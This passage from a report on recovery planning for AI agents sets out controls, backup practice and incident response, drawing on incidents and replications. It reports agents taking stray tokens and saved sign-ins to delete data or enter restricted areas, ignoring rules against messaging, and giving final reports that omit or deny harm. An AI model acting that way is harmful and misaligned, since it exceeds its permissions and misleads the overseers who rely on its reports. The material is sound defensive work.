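The wrong dates are harder to assess because the website never goes down. If the firm measured the RTO only by whether the website responds, it would record no disruption while guests arrived at occupied cottages. Every backup the firm still has contains the error. Even an older clean copy would not solve the problem by itself, because restoring it would erase the genuine bookings made since.

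Druva similarly argues that diagnosis can be slow. When an agent uses a valid credential, the logs show an authorised user doing ordinary things, so staff may spend days working out which backup is sound. Druva sells a product that does this work, so it has reason to stress the difficulty. The delay is likely to be worst when an agent has altered data and left the service running, because that is harder to spot than a missing database. A company can time its own diagnosis by rehearsing it.

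### When the agent itself is unavailable

The more work an agent does, the more a company depends on it. APRA found that some firms relied heavily on one provider for many uses of AI, and that few had shown robust contingency plans or tested how they would leave or replace a critical provider. It says firms need credible fallback processes wherever AI supports critical operations.

At the booking firm, the agent's 200 daily tasks would take a person 20 hours at six minutes each. One engineer could do 80 of them in an eight-hour shift, so the firm has to know in advance which tasks keep the bookings running and which can wait. If 50 a day are urgent, one engineer can cope for two days and then work through the backlog. If 150 are urgent, the firm needs more people who know how to do them, and they may be hard to find if the agent has been doing the job for a year.

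The company may also stop the agent itself. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England warns AI agents could need new rules* reports that Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England has suggested that firms may need "kill switches" to halt AI-driven activity when problems emerge. A company with such a switch also needs a plan for the hours after somebody uses it.

This affects the deletion scenarios too. Once an agent has deleted a database, the firm should withdraw the agent's credentials until somebody understands why it happened, so the recovery plan can't depend on the agent. Suppose the agent ran the last recovery drill and restored the copy in an hour and a half, but an engineer would need three hours by hand. The total recovery time rises from three and a half hours to five, which misses the RTO. If staff then need two hours to re-enter missing bookings, the disruption lasts seven hours, only one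 hour short of the limit.

### How the threat model changes the expected loss

The firm now wants to know how much money is at stake. Suppose that each task has a 1-in-100,000 chance of a destructive error. At 200 tasks a day, the agent does 73,000 tasks a year, so the expected number of destructive errors is

λ = 73,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.73 a year.

If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is

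1 − e^(−λ) = 1 − e^(−0.73) ≈ 52%.

An error rate that sounds negligible for one task therefore gives about a 50% chance of a destructive error within a year. The replications by Wang and colleagues suggest that real errors would not be independent, because an agent tends to repeat a mistake when it gets the same task again. The average number of errors per year could then stay the same, but the errors would cluster, so some years would have several and more years would have none.

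The firm would lose $20,000 if the backups survived and $500,000 if they did not. Let b be the probability that the backups are lost, given that the agent has destroyed the live data. Then

expected annual loss = λ × [b × $500,000 + (1 − b) × $20,000].

Everything except b stays the same in the following three cases:

| Situation | b | Expected annual loss | Chance of losing data and backups in a year |
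|---|---|---|---|
| One credential reaches data and backups | 100% | $365,000 | 52% |
| Separate backup that fails 5% of the time, for unrelated reasons | 5% | $32,120 | 3.6% |
| Separate backup that an agent searching for credentials reaches or that fails, 30% of the time in all | 30% | $119,720 | 20% |

The choice of threat model affects this calculation through the correlation between the two losses. A planner who models the agent as a component that fails at random will assume that a separate backup fails independently, and will use 5%. One who models it as an insider who borrows other people's passwords will use something like 30%, and will expect to lose nearly four times as much, even if both planners agree on how often the agent makes a destructive error and on the cost of each outcome.

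A hostile agent might also attack more often, which would raise λ. The example leaves that out to isolate the effect of b.

With a shared credential, b is 100% under every model, so the disagreement matters only once the firm has separated the backups. How hard the firm should then look for a stray key to the backup account depends on which model is right.

Separating the backup cuts the expected loss by 91% whatever the error rate λ, because λ multiplies every row of the table. This assumes that the agent can't reach the backup. If errors were ten times rarer, the first two figures would be $36,500 and $3,212. The error rate still matters for deciding how much to pay for the separation.

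An average can also understate the danger to a small business. In most years the firm would lose either nothing or $500,000, and never the average of $365,000. If it has only $300,000 in reserve, a single deletion could close it.

### Why testing cannot establish the rate

The 1-in-100,000 figure is invented, and the firm would struggle to replace it with a measured one. By the rule that n harmless tasks put the 95% upper limit at about 3/n, it would need

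n ≈ 3 × 100,000 = 300,000

harmless tasks in a row to show that the rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000. At 73,000 tasks a year, that would take just over four years.

An agent whose true rate was exactly the target of 1 in 100,000 would probably fail this test, because it would have only about a 5% chance of completing 300,000 tasks without a destructive error. A firm whose agent passed would still have to allow for a 52% chance of such an error each year. To show with the same confidence that these errors happen no more than once a decade, the firm would need to run the agent for 30 years without one.

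The firm could run many copies of the agent at once in a test environment and finish in days, but that environment might lack the details that cause the damage, such as an old token in a forgotten file or a script that someone pointed at the live database. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies say that current evaluation methods only partly capture real conditions, and that agents may behave differently while being evaluated. APRA similarly criticises firms that rely on checking samples at one point in time, which it considers ill suited to AI models whose behaviour changes.

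A new version of the model raises the same difficulty, because the tasks the old version completed cleanly are weak evidence about the new one. ISO recommends repeating the impact analysis periodically, for example every year, and whenever something significant changes. A new model, tool or credential should count as a significant change. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, notes that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

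Tests are much better at finding particular hazards than at measuring how rare they are. If an agent deletes the wrong volume half the time when two volumes have similar names, ten rehearsals of that task will almost certainly reveal the problem. The firm should rehearse its scenarios and fix what it finds, but a clean result applies only to the situations it thought of.

The company should therefore start its planning from the consequences. It can compare a five-day recovery with an eight-hour limit without knowing how often the deletion will happen, and it cannot rule out that it will happen every other year. Similarly, the agencies advise that until evaluation methods mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

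A planner who ignores likelihood altogether could justify spending any amount against any disaster. The blast-radius map limits this by confining the analysis to what the agent's credentials permit, but someone still has to judge roughly which of those scenarios are plausible.

### What regulators require

Financial regulators mostly expect firms to cover agents under existing resilience rules, and have not written a separate rule requiring impact analyses to list them. APRA comes closest. In its letter, APRA expects firms to assess how their reliance on AI affects business continuity, and to keep an inventory of their AI tools and uses. It said in an accompanying statement that it was not proposing additional requirements at this stage, but in the letter it also threatens stronger supervision, and enforcement where appropriate, against firms that fail to manage AI risks. An Australian bank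 would therefore be unwise to treat the letter as optional.

According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) also relies on existing requirements, including those on operational resilience, and does not plan to introduce AI-specific rules. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called this approach "wait-and-see" and said the regulators were not doing enough. The FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury later said in a joint statement on advanced AI and cyber resilience that firms should be able to recover quickly from disruption, but that the statement was not intended to introduce new expectations.

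American banking regulators left agents out of the model risk guidance they issued in April 2026. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* quotes a footnote that places generative and agentic AI outside the guidance's scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". According to the next sentence, a bank's general risk management should still guide its controls over anything the guidance does not cover, so agents are not exempt from controls. But the footnote gives a bank little help in deciding what to do.

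Financial firms in the European Union must follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). *The 2026 Compliance Checklist for AI Agents in Banking* (Graham, 2026), written by an employee of a software vendor, lists DORA's four-hour deadline for reporting major incidents among the duties of a bank that uses agents. The deadline is not specific to AI, but it matters for the recovery plan because a bank whose agent has caused a major outage may have to report it while engineers are still investigating the cause.

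The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October 2026. Firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. When the FSB presented the draft in July, it said in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) that the practices were not intended as an international standard or a prescriptive approach.

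The FSB also removed advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees", and now says that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. In *Why AI agent recoverability is vital for business resilience*, Cassidy still recommends managing agents as new employees, but puts their mistakes in a separate continuity category, "non-human error". He works for Rubrik, which sells recovery products. The two positions are compatible if a company applies its staff controls, such as limited access and monitoring, to agents without assuming that they will make the same mistakes as people.

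The guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners applies beyond finance, but it is advisory. It recommends that organisations develop and test procedures for recovering from a compromised agent, and that they use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A booking firm that followed this advice would not give its agent a token that can delete the booking database.

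## Which controls limit what an agent can destroy?

The booking firm now knows what its agent's credentials could delete. A control is a technical or organisational measure that prevents, limits or detects harm. The useful controls here either reduce what the agent could delete or stop a deletion before it happens. In the threat model, an agent picks its own steps, may try another when one fails, and may follow text that a stranger has planted, so a control has to work even if the agent ignores its instructions.

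The firm can test a control by imagining the most destructive command the model could request and checking whether the control would block it. A cloud provider would reject the command if it found no valid permission, but an instruction in the prompt would not stop it. Crane reached the same view after losing PocketOS's database: "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." He wanted enforcement built into the token system and the code that handles deletions.

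### Rules and warnings in the prompt

Text in the prompt can still lower the odds of harm. For each of their five models, Wang and colleagues used the 7 to 11 replications in which it had most reliably done damage. With nothing changed, the models caused harm in 85% to 98% of these sessions. When the user's message restated the rule, in the replications that had one, they did so in 67% to 80%.

Harm fell for all five models when a warning after each tool output named both the hazard and its consequence. In the Replit rebuild, the warning stated that the tests drop the production database. Harm fell to 1 of 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but stayed as high as 62% for others. A note that gave the fact without the consequence left harm at 58% to 82%, and a note of the same length on another subject left it at 83% to 98%. An engineer should therefore write "running the tests deletes the live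 customer table" rather than just "the tests and the live site share a database".

Repeating the warning after every output is probably worthwhile. When Wang and colleagues replayed 208 harmful sessions from the first harmful step, they found 19 in which only an early warning halved the harm and six in which only a late one did.

Agents cause less harm when the task names a safe way to do the job. Some replications contained a safe method that the task didn't name, such as a command that ran the tests against a temporary database, and the models still caused harm in 67% to 100% of sessions. Naming that command in the task cut harm to between 17% and 60% of sessions.

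People can only write warnings about hazards they know about. Wang and colleagues had incident reports to work from, but PocketOS did not know what its own token could do.

In a rebuild of the first stage of the Hugging Face incident, a change to the environment kept agents off a shared message board, but a rule did not. Half the agents could not finish their task because another agent held the key they needed. When a line in the configuration listed the board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests there. When the same line listed a read-only mirror instead, none of the 70 agents posted, although the board was still running. In another run, a rule forbade messaging other workers, and 39 of the 50 agents without a key posted anyway. The prompt in that run also had an extra sentence about scoring, which may have raised the number.

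### Credentials and permissions

The most dependable control is to withhold production credentials from the agent. An agent that writes and tests software gets a credential for staging only, and the production credentials stay in an account it cannot use. If it tries to delete a live database, the provider refuses the request, regardless of why the agent made it. This control does not help a company whose agent has to work on production, such as the booking firm.

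That firm has to apply the principle of least privilege instead, granting the agent only the permissions a task needs, for only as long as it needs them. The booking firm's maintenance token can delete databases and backups, but the agent doesn't need either permission to restart services or enlarge volumes. The firm can remove those permissions and issue a separate token when the agent has to delete a volume, valid only for that volume and for ten minutes. Forgotten copies of that token are harmless once it expires, but the time limit doesn't prevent a mistake made within the ten minutes. A person or a separate program has to issue the tokens, because expiry offers little protection if the agent can issue its own.

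Narrow permissions are hard to write by hand. *AGENTGUARDIAN* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a travel recommendation agent, whose policy would have to list every destination and landmark it may look up. The system instead records the agent's ordinary work during a trial period and works out which inputs and sequences of tool calls are normal. It then raises an alert or stops the agent when a call falls outside that pattern. The method assumes that nothing misleading happens during the trial. For an operations agent, it might block an emergency repair that never came up in the trial, or allow a routine test run that wipes a shared database.

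Permissions can also depend on who is asking. Tallam proposes that each step of delegation should only ever reduce authority. If a person asks one agent to do something and that agent passes the work to another, the last agent may do only what everyone in the chain may do:

effective authority = person's permissions ∩ first agent's permissions ∩ second agent's permissions.

This rule would have stopped the malicious employee in the Australian example, because only the patching agent had permission to delete the firewall logs. It is less useful when the person asking has wide permissions, as the engineer using Amazon's Kiro did. Tallam measured only the core of the policy engine and has not tested the whole design with live agents.

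These controls can fail if the agent can reach a stronger credential. Removing stray secrets means moving every password, key, token and saved login that the agent can read to somewhere it cannot reach. Wang and colleagues recreated an incident in which an OpenAI agent accessed Australian government health portals. The five models they tested used the browser's saved sign-in to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions, and in none of the 30 control sessions. A search that covers only text files would miss a browser or command-line tool that somebody left signed in. People also keep creating new secrets, so the company has to repeat the search.

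### What national cyber agencies advise

Official advice on agent privileges is mostly ordinary access control, applied strictly. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Their more specific recommendations include:

- Give each agent its own identity and its own keys.
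- Issue credentials for high-impact actions only at the moment of need, and let them expire when the job is done.
- Check permission at every call, since a decision made at start-up may be out of date.
- Prevent agents from changing their own privileges or writing to the logs.
- Require a person's approval before an agent deletes critical records, and let designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need it.

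The agencies also suggest giving an agent little access at first and widening it in stages, with a way to roll back if something fails. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published Canada's edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), in July.

In August, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) urged companies to use sandboxes, oversight and tight access controls (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). For agents that defend networks, the NCSC has also outlined a way to rate the risk of each action, so that a company can automate the safest ones first. The safest actions often involve advising a person rather than making changes to a system. The NCSC's Dave Chismon warned that more research is needed on how to prove that "low risk" actions really are low risk (ITPro, *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*). The same doubt applies to operations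 agents, because restarting a service may be safe on one server but cause an outage on another.

American advice developed more slowly. NIST's cybersecurity centre released a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation in February 2026. A security chief quoted in IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* described the government's efforts as "barely starting". In October, NIST and two other agencies listed ten voluntary practices for handling rogue-agent incidents, from preparation to reporting (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*).

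At a conference that month, Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said, "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles," according to MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026). Kiro had been given a human user's privileges in this way.

### Limits on destructive commands

Some agents need permission to delete things, but a company can limit how they use it. Many cloud providers let customers mark a database as protected, and won't delete it until someone removes the mark. This works only if the agent's credential cannot remove the mark. Otherwise, an agent whose deletion request is refused may remove the mark and try again.

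Deletion protection also has to cover every route to the data. Railway's 48-hour delay left a gap that Railway (2026) closed only after the PocketOS deletion, so that an "overeager agent" could no longer wipe out data in one request. Even complete protection against deleting a database does not stop a command from emptying every table in it, as happened to the Railway customer who lost all their tables.

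A cap limits how much an agent can delete, change or spend in a given time. If the OpenClaw assistant that deleted more than 200 emails had been limited to ten deletions an hour, its user would probably have noticed before most of them were gone. A cap would also help in the overload scenario, where agents flood a system with tickets. It does little when the first action does the most damage, as at PocketOS, which lost its database through a single request that a limit of one deletion an hour would have allowed. A cap on the amount of data each request can affect would be more useful there, if the system can work out that amount before carrying out the request.

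Another option is a gate, a program between the agent and its tools that examines each proposed action. Simple gates compare the action with lists of allowed or forbidden commands. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) used 2,643 invented tool calls to test gates in which AI models judge whether an action breaks a written rule, such as one against permanently deleting data. With one-sentence rules, the eight best models detected 85% to 90% of the hazardous actions. When each rule also included examples and counterexamples, seven models detected about 98% and missed 0.5% to 1.3% altogether.

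At the booking firm, which expects 0.73 destructive errors a year, a gate that missed 1.3% of them would let through

0.73 × 0.013 ≈ 0.0095 a year,

or about one a century. The firm should not plan on that figure. Beno works for a company that builds such a gate, a language model wrote the test cases, and he did not establish whether the gates withstand deliberate deception. The errors would not be independent either, since a gate that misses a hazard once may well miss it every time the agent repeats the task.

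Beno's main tests also gave the gates only the proposed call and a few details about where it would run. With so little information, a gate might not flag the command to run the software tests in the Replit rebuild, because the danger lies in the files that the command uses. When Beno kept only the opening part of actions over 16 kilobytes, 19 of 21 models detected far fewer hazards, though he tested only 20 such actions.

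### Confirmation by a person

A confirmation step works only if the agent cannot complete it itself. Asking the caller to type the volume's name may slow down a hurried person, but an agent can type it instantly. Crane suggested approval through a separate channel, such as a text message or email, though email is a poor choice if the agent can read the mailbox.

The approval request also has to show what will happen. Someone who thinks the agent is working in staging might approve "Delete volume 7f3a?" but is much less likely to approve "Delete the live bookings database and all its backups?" by accident. The program that sends the request should take this description from the cloud provider's records, not from the agent, which may have misunderstood what it is deleting.

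A person can approve a dangerous step if they don't recognise the danger and the request doesn't show it, and people who see too many requests stop reading them. Approval can also fail through the "approval evasion" that Tallam describes, so the company should require approval for the outcome, however the agent reaches it, rather than for one named command.

### Changed tools and outside data

Many agents use tools that other people publish and can change at any time. After a user approves a harmless tool, its publisher may alter the description that tells the agent how to use it. A company can guard against this by storing a hash of the approved description, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. At every call, the program compares the current description's hash with the stored one and asks for fresh approval if they differ.

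In a replication of an incident in which a tool changed after the user approved it, harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when approval depended on the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it depended on a hash of the tool's description. The hash doesn't help if the tool was already malicious when the user approved it. It also doesn't detect a change to the tool's code, so a company that can obtain the code should hash that too.

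Data-flow tracking labels each piece of data the agent reads with its source and applies rules to actions that use it. If a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to send the booking records to an outside address, the program blocks anything sent there because the address is labelled as coming from a stranger's message. Similar rules can apply to confidential data. In an example from Tallam, an agent that has read confidential material cannot send anything outside the company later in the session, even though it normally could.

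Tracking where data comes from is much less useful against ordinary mistakes. If an agent picks the wrong volume from the company's own list, the data is labelled as trusted, so the label gives no reason to stop the agent.

### How the defences performed in tests

Wang and colleagues added defences to 62 of their replications, taken from the incident reports or the vendors' fixes. For some replications, they also wrote a variant in which the same harmful action took a different form. The table totals the sessions across all five models.

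| Kind of defence | Sessions with harm | Sessions with harm when the action changed form |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 |
| Tool-layer checks, including allowed and forbidden lists, narrow credentials and caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Data-flow tracking | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

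With tool-layer checks, each of the five models had 3 to 7 harmful sessions out of 144 to 154. Results with instructions and labels varied far more by model. These controls failed in about a quarter of sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and in few or none with the other three.

Tool-layer checks that recognised actions by their wording became much weaker when the wording changed. Narrow credentials are less vulnerable to this because the provider checks what a request would do, not how the agent phrased it. The test results combine both kinds of check, so they do not show how well narrow credentials work alone.

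The zeros for confirmation need some caution because each model had only 27 such sessions. By the 3/n rule, zero harm in 27 sessions is compatible with a harm rate of up to 11%. The simulated user also never got tired and approved only actions that the task had asked for. Each defence ran on the incidents it suited, so the table does not prove that data-flow tracking would prevent a mistaken deletion better than a narrow credential.

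### Which controls hold under each threat model

A company's choice of controls depends partly on whether it models its agent as a component that fails at random, an insider who makes mistakes, or an adversary. The following judgements are based on how each control works, because nobody has tested all the controls against the three models.

| Control | Component that fails at random | Privileged insider who errs | Adversary |
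|---|---|---|---|
| Separate production credentials | Holds | Holds if no other credential is within reach | Holds unless it steals a credential or breaks in |
| Narrow, short-lived permissions | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Limits the loss, but it will use all it has |
| Removal of stray secrets | Makes no difference | Holds if the search was complete | Helps, but it will look harder |
| Deletion protection | Holds | Holds if the agent cannot switch it off | Holds for deletion, but it may corrupt the data instead |
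| Caps on rate and volume | Stop runaway repetition | Limit the loss | Slow it down |
| Confirmation by a person | Holds if the request shows the effect | Holds if the request shows the effect | Weaker, because it may mislead the person |
| Approval tied to a tool's exact content | Makes little difference | Stops the use of a changed tool | Stops an outsider who changes a tool |
| Data-flow tracking | Makes little difference | Makes little difference to wrong-target mistakes | Stops many planted instructions and leaks |
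| Warning that names the hazard | Makes no difference | Lowers the chance of harm | Unreliable, and may point out a target |

Separate credentials and narrow permissions are useful under every threat model, so a company can start with them before deciding how to classify its agent. Removing stray secrets matters because an agent can search for passwords, a risk that a planner who thinks of the agent as a disk would miss. Data-flow tracking and fixed tool approvals matter most for an agent that reads messages from strangers or uses outside tools.

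### Breaking the PocketOS sequence

At PocketOS, the agent searched for a token, found the one for domains and used it to delete the volume. PocketOS could have interrupted this sequence by keeping the token where the agent could not read it, without any change by Cursor or Railway. The agent might then have looked for another credential, but with none in reach it could not have deleted the volume.

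Other controls could have worked at later steps. A token set to expire after each domain change would probably have expired before the agent found it. A token limited to domain operations could not have deleted the volume, but Railway did not offer one. Two further controls also depended on Railway. A confirmation sent to Crane's phone would have let him refuse the deletion, if it had said that the volume held live data. Deletion protection on the API would have stopped the request or delayed its effect.

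Several controls would have made little or no difference. The agent already had a rule against destructive commands, at least for git. A limit on the number of deletions would not have helped because one deletion was enough. Data-flow tracking would have caught nothing because no text from an outside party was involved.

According to Crane, nobody at PocketOS knew how much the domain token could do, so a search for dangerous tokens would have missed it. A company therefore has to move every production credential out of the agent's reach, including those that look harmless.

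## How is service restored after an agent has destroyed something?

Preventive controls make destructive errors rarer, but they do not shorten the outage when one gets through. Suppose the booking firm's controls limit it to one database loss in ten years, but staff then need five days to rebuild the bookings. Downtime averages only 12 hours a year, but the single outage lasts 120 hours. The firm can tolerate only eight hours at a time and has set itself an RTO of four, so it can meet those limits only by recovering faster.

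An agent can also do damage with permissions it needs. If it installs updates, it can install one that shifts the arrival dates of bookings, and a token with fewer permissions would not prevent this. The firm needs to know whether it can reverse each change the agent can make, and how.

### Which actions have an undo

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring something exactly: a full record of the earlier state exists, whoever has to restore it can do so without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

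PocketOS failed the second condition, because only Railway could restore the surviving copy. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether recovery was possible, according to *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026), a retelling of the incident on the blog gu-log.

The third condition rules out an exact undo for much of what an agent does outside the company. A recipient may return a mistaken payment, but the company can't take back an email that a customer has read. At best, it can compensate by taking a second action to offset the first, such as refunding a wrong charge. Tallam bases rollback on the "saga" pattern, in which each step of a long job has a compensating step prepared in advance. He would sort actions beforehand into those the company can compensate for fully, partly or not at all, and require explicit authorisation for the last group.

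Sorting agents' actions by how reversible they are takes judgement. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can call and put 115 of them (21%) in their least reversible class, but the labels are drafts. When Sufi rated 148 of the tools with help from an AI system, only 75 of his ratings matched the draft labels, and 67 of the others put the tool in a less reversible class. A company should therefore classify actions itself and treat any unclassified action as irreversible, as Waghmare and Sufi's software does by default.

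Restoring data can also cause damage. In the researchers' tests on text files, restoring the whole earlier version erased any changes other people had made since the agent's edit. Merging the two versions kept those changes when they were in a separate paragraph, but left overlapping edits unresolved. This kind of loss can be hard to notice in a database. When the researchers undid an agent's work by removing a table it had created, they also lost a row added later, even though the database looked exactly as it had before the agent started.

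### Five ways to recover data

The table lists the main recovery mechanisms. None of them can undo a payment, a message or a disclosure, though staging can hold some of these actions back before they happen.

| Mechanism | What it keeps | Most data lost (RPO it can meet) | Changes to data it cannot reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup in a separate account | Periodic copies under a different credential | The interval between copies plus the copying time | Errors older than the oldest copy |
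| Immutable backup | Copies that no one can alter or delete before a set date | The same, since it depends on the schedule | Errors older than the oldest copy |
| Point-in-time recovery | A full copy and a log of every later change | Usually minutes | Errors from before the log begins |
| Delayed deletion | The deleted item itself, for a fixed period | None from before the deletion, if someone acts in time | Changes made inside a database that still exists |
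| Staging | The original, until a person accepts the changes | None before acceptance | Changes already accepted or made outside the staging area |

### Backups out of the agent's reach

A separate backup account needs its own administrators and credentials. It is safest for that account to fetch the copies itself, using a read-only credential for production, because production then has no password for the backups. If production has to send the copies, its credential should allow it to add files but not overwrite or delete them. The encryption key needs the same protection, since an agent can make the backup unreadable by deleting the key.

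The schedule has to be slightly tighter than the RPO suggests:

most data lost = interval between copies + time to make a copy.

If the booking firm starts a copy every hour and each takes ten minutes, a deletion just before the 11:00 copy finishes leaves only the 10:00 copy. The firm loses nearly 70 minutes of bookings and misses its one-hour RPO. To meet that target, it would have to start a copy every 50 minutes.

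Cloud providers' standard backup schedules may be much less frequent. Railway's documentation page *Backups* lists daily copies kept for six days, weekly copies kept for 27 days and monthly copies kept for 89 days. Daily copies cannot meet a one-hour RPO. But the weekly copies would help with the wrong arrival dates that the firm noticed only after ten days, because every daily copy still kept by then would contain the error.

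Immutable backups protect against an agent that finds a stray key to the backup account. The storage provider enforces the retention date, and under the strictest settings even the account's administrator cannot shorten it. The copies also preserve any errors in the data, so the retention period has to be longer than the time the company might take to notice a problem. Until the retention date passes, the company has to pay for the storage and cannot remove a customer's details from it.

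Versioning, a common storage feature, keeps earlier versions of a file after someone deletes or overwrites it, but an agent whose credential allows it to delete old versions can still remove them all.

### Returning to a chosen moment

Many databases record every change in a log. For point-in-time recovery, staff restore the last full copy and replay the log up to a chosen moment, such as just before an agent emptied a table. If the server sends its log to separate storage every five minutes, the firm should lose at most about five minutes of data. This makes the method well suited to undoing commands that remove tables while the database is still running.

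Replaying a long transaction log can take hours, so a company may meet its recovery point objective (RPO), which limits data loss, and still miss its recovery time objective (RTO), which limits downtime. Returning the whole database to an earlier time would also discard valid records added since then, so it is often better to restore the old state into a second database and copy only the missing records back. The log also needs a separate credential, so that an agent able to delete the database can't delete the log with it.

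### Delayed deletion at Railway

With delayed deletion, the provider hides the data and erases it only after a waiting period. After the PocketOS loss, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API, as its *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays deleting the backups too.

The delay helps only if the customer knows how to use it. In the support thread *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a customer tried and failed to access a deleted volume by reattaching it. Railway's automated reply explained that a volume is frozen during the 48 hours and is restored through a link emailed to the workspace's administrators. If a volume is deleted on Friday evening, the link works until Sunday evening, so a company that doesn't read email at weekends could miss the deadline.

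### Staging an agent's changes

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. After each command, it shows the agent which files changed and saves a snapshot that the agent can return to.

YoloFS was tested on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of the tasks. With it, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it mistook the damage for part of the task. For example, it accepted a deployment script's deletion of the source folder, though the user could still reject the deletion. The test projects had at most 41 lines of code. In a larger project, a user reviewing hundreds of changed files might also overlook the damage.

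YoloFS covers only files, so a request to a cloud provider to delete a database would take effect immediately. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends staging to actions that have effects outside the computer. The agent changes local files in a shadow copy, and its messages and requests to outside services wait in an outbox until software has checked the whole task. For example, an agent investigating an outage might read a log that contains a secret key, summarise the log and draft a chat message from the summary. Each step looks routine, but software that checks the whole sequence can stop the message before it reveals the key.

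In 45 test workflows that would otherwise have broken a policy, Cordon stopped the forbidden action every time, compared with 14 times for adapted versions of existing defences. Chen and colleagues built the system, the workflows and the adapted defences, so Cordon may do less well elsewhere. An outbox is also a poor fit for some operations work, because an agent that needs a server to restart before it can continue cannot leave the restart until the end.

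Few agent systems offer a rollback mechanism. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state between tasks, found one in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

### Restore tests

A team can't be sure a backup works until someone has restored it. The nightly job may have copied an empty folder, the encryption key may be missing, or the restore may take nine hours when the recovery time objective (RTO) allows four. Mastiff lost a television season before it learned that its backups had not worked.

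A restore test should show whether staff can recover the data, how long recovery takes and whether the restored data is correct. Staff should run the test without the agent, using only the credentials they would still have after an incident. To check that the data is correct, the firm could compare a sample of restored bookings with the confirmation emails sent to guests, since a record count would not reveal errors such as a wrong arrival date.

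Alexey Grigorev automated restore testing after the DataTalks.Club deletion. He writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* that he had never fully tested restoring a working database from a backup. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, now takes a backup at 2 a.m. each day. About an hour later, a script builds a new database from it, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. A second script checks that the database answers a simple query, then stops it and keeps it as a standby. The previous night's copy is then deleted. Grigorev now finds out within hours if a backup won't restore, but he could still lose almost a day of students' work, and one query would not reveal subtle errors.

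He made several other changes:

- He keeps backups that Terraform does not manage, including copies in Amazon's S3 file storage with versioning switched on.
- He moved Terraform's state file to S3, so that a new computer no longer starts with an empty list of infrastructure.
- He switched on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, though a command can still switch it off.
- He stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. He reviews each plan and runs any destructive step himself.

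In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev said that he also rebuilds a local database from the exported files for experiments, which gives the files a second test. He kept everything in one AWS account because separate accounts seemed too much work for one person. A credential with full control of that account could therefore still delete the live database, the standby and the exports. Making the exports immutable would remove much of that risk without a second account.

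### The first hour

Staff should stop the agent before asking it what happened. Abdelwahab observes that an agent tends to carry on after a mistake, and may make things worse while trying to fix it. Stopping it means ending the session, disabling scheduled runs and halting any other agents that act on its output. The cloud provider may still be carrying out commands it has already accepted, so staff also need to check for deletions in progress and cancel them if they can.

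Next they revoke its credentials, including those it could have found. The booking firm would revoke both the maintenance token and the deployment key, even if the logs so far show only one of them in use. Staff should also look for credentials the agent created. They should block its identity altogether, because some temporary tokens keep working until they expire. The people doing the recovery need their own credential, stored where the agent could never read it. Otherwise, revoking the deployment key may lock them out too.

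Staff then preserve the evidence. Wang and colleagues found that public reports seldom include the model's version, its standing instructions, the agent program, the earlier conversation or the tool output from just before the harmful step. The company has all of this at the time of the incident, but can lose it when someone closes a session or an old log expires. Staff should copy it immediately, along with the cloud provider's own record of requests. They should also copy any damaged disk before restoring over it, because it may contain bookings newer than the last backup.

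Responders then determine the damage by examining the systems. They can compare the provider's current list of databases, volumes and backups with the last known inventory, and the number of records in each table with the latest backup. For actions outside the company, the payment provider and the mail server keep their own records of the payments and emails sent.

The agent's account can suggest where to look first, but it is no substitute for these checks. In the incidents that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in more than half of the harmful sessions, and GPT-5.6 Luna's did so in 18 of 49 (37%). These rates may differ in ordinary use, but a company that relied on such messages would often restore too little or nothing. It might also give up too early if the agent wrongly reported that a rollback was impossible, as Replit's did.

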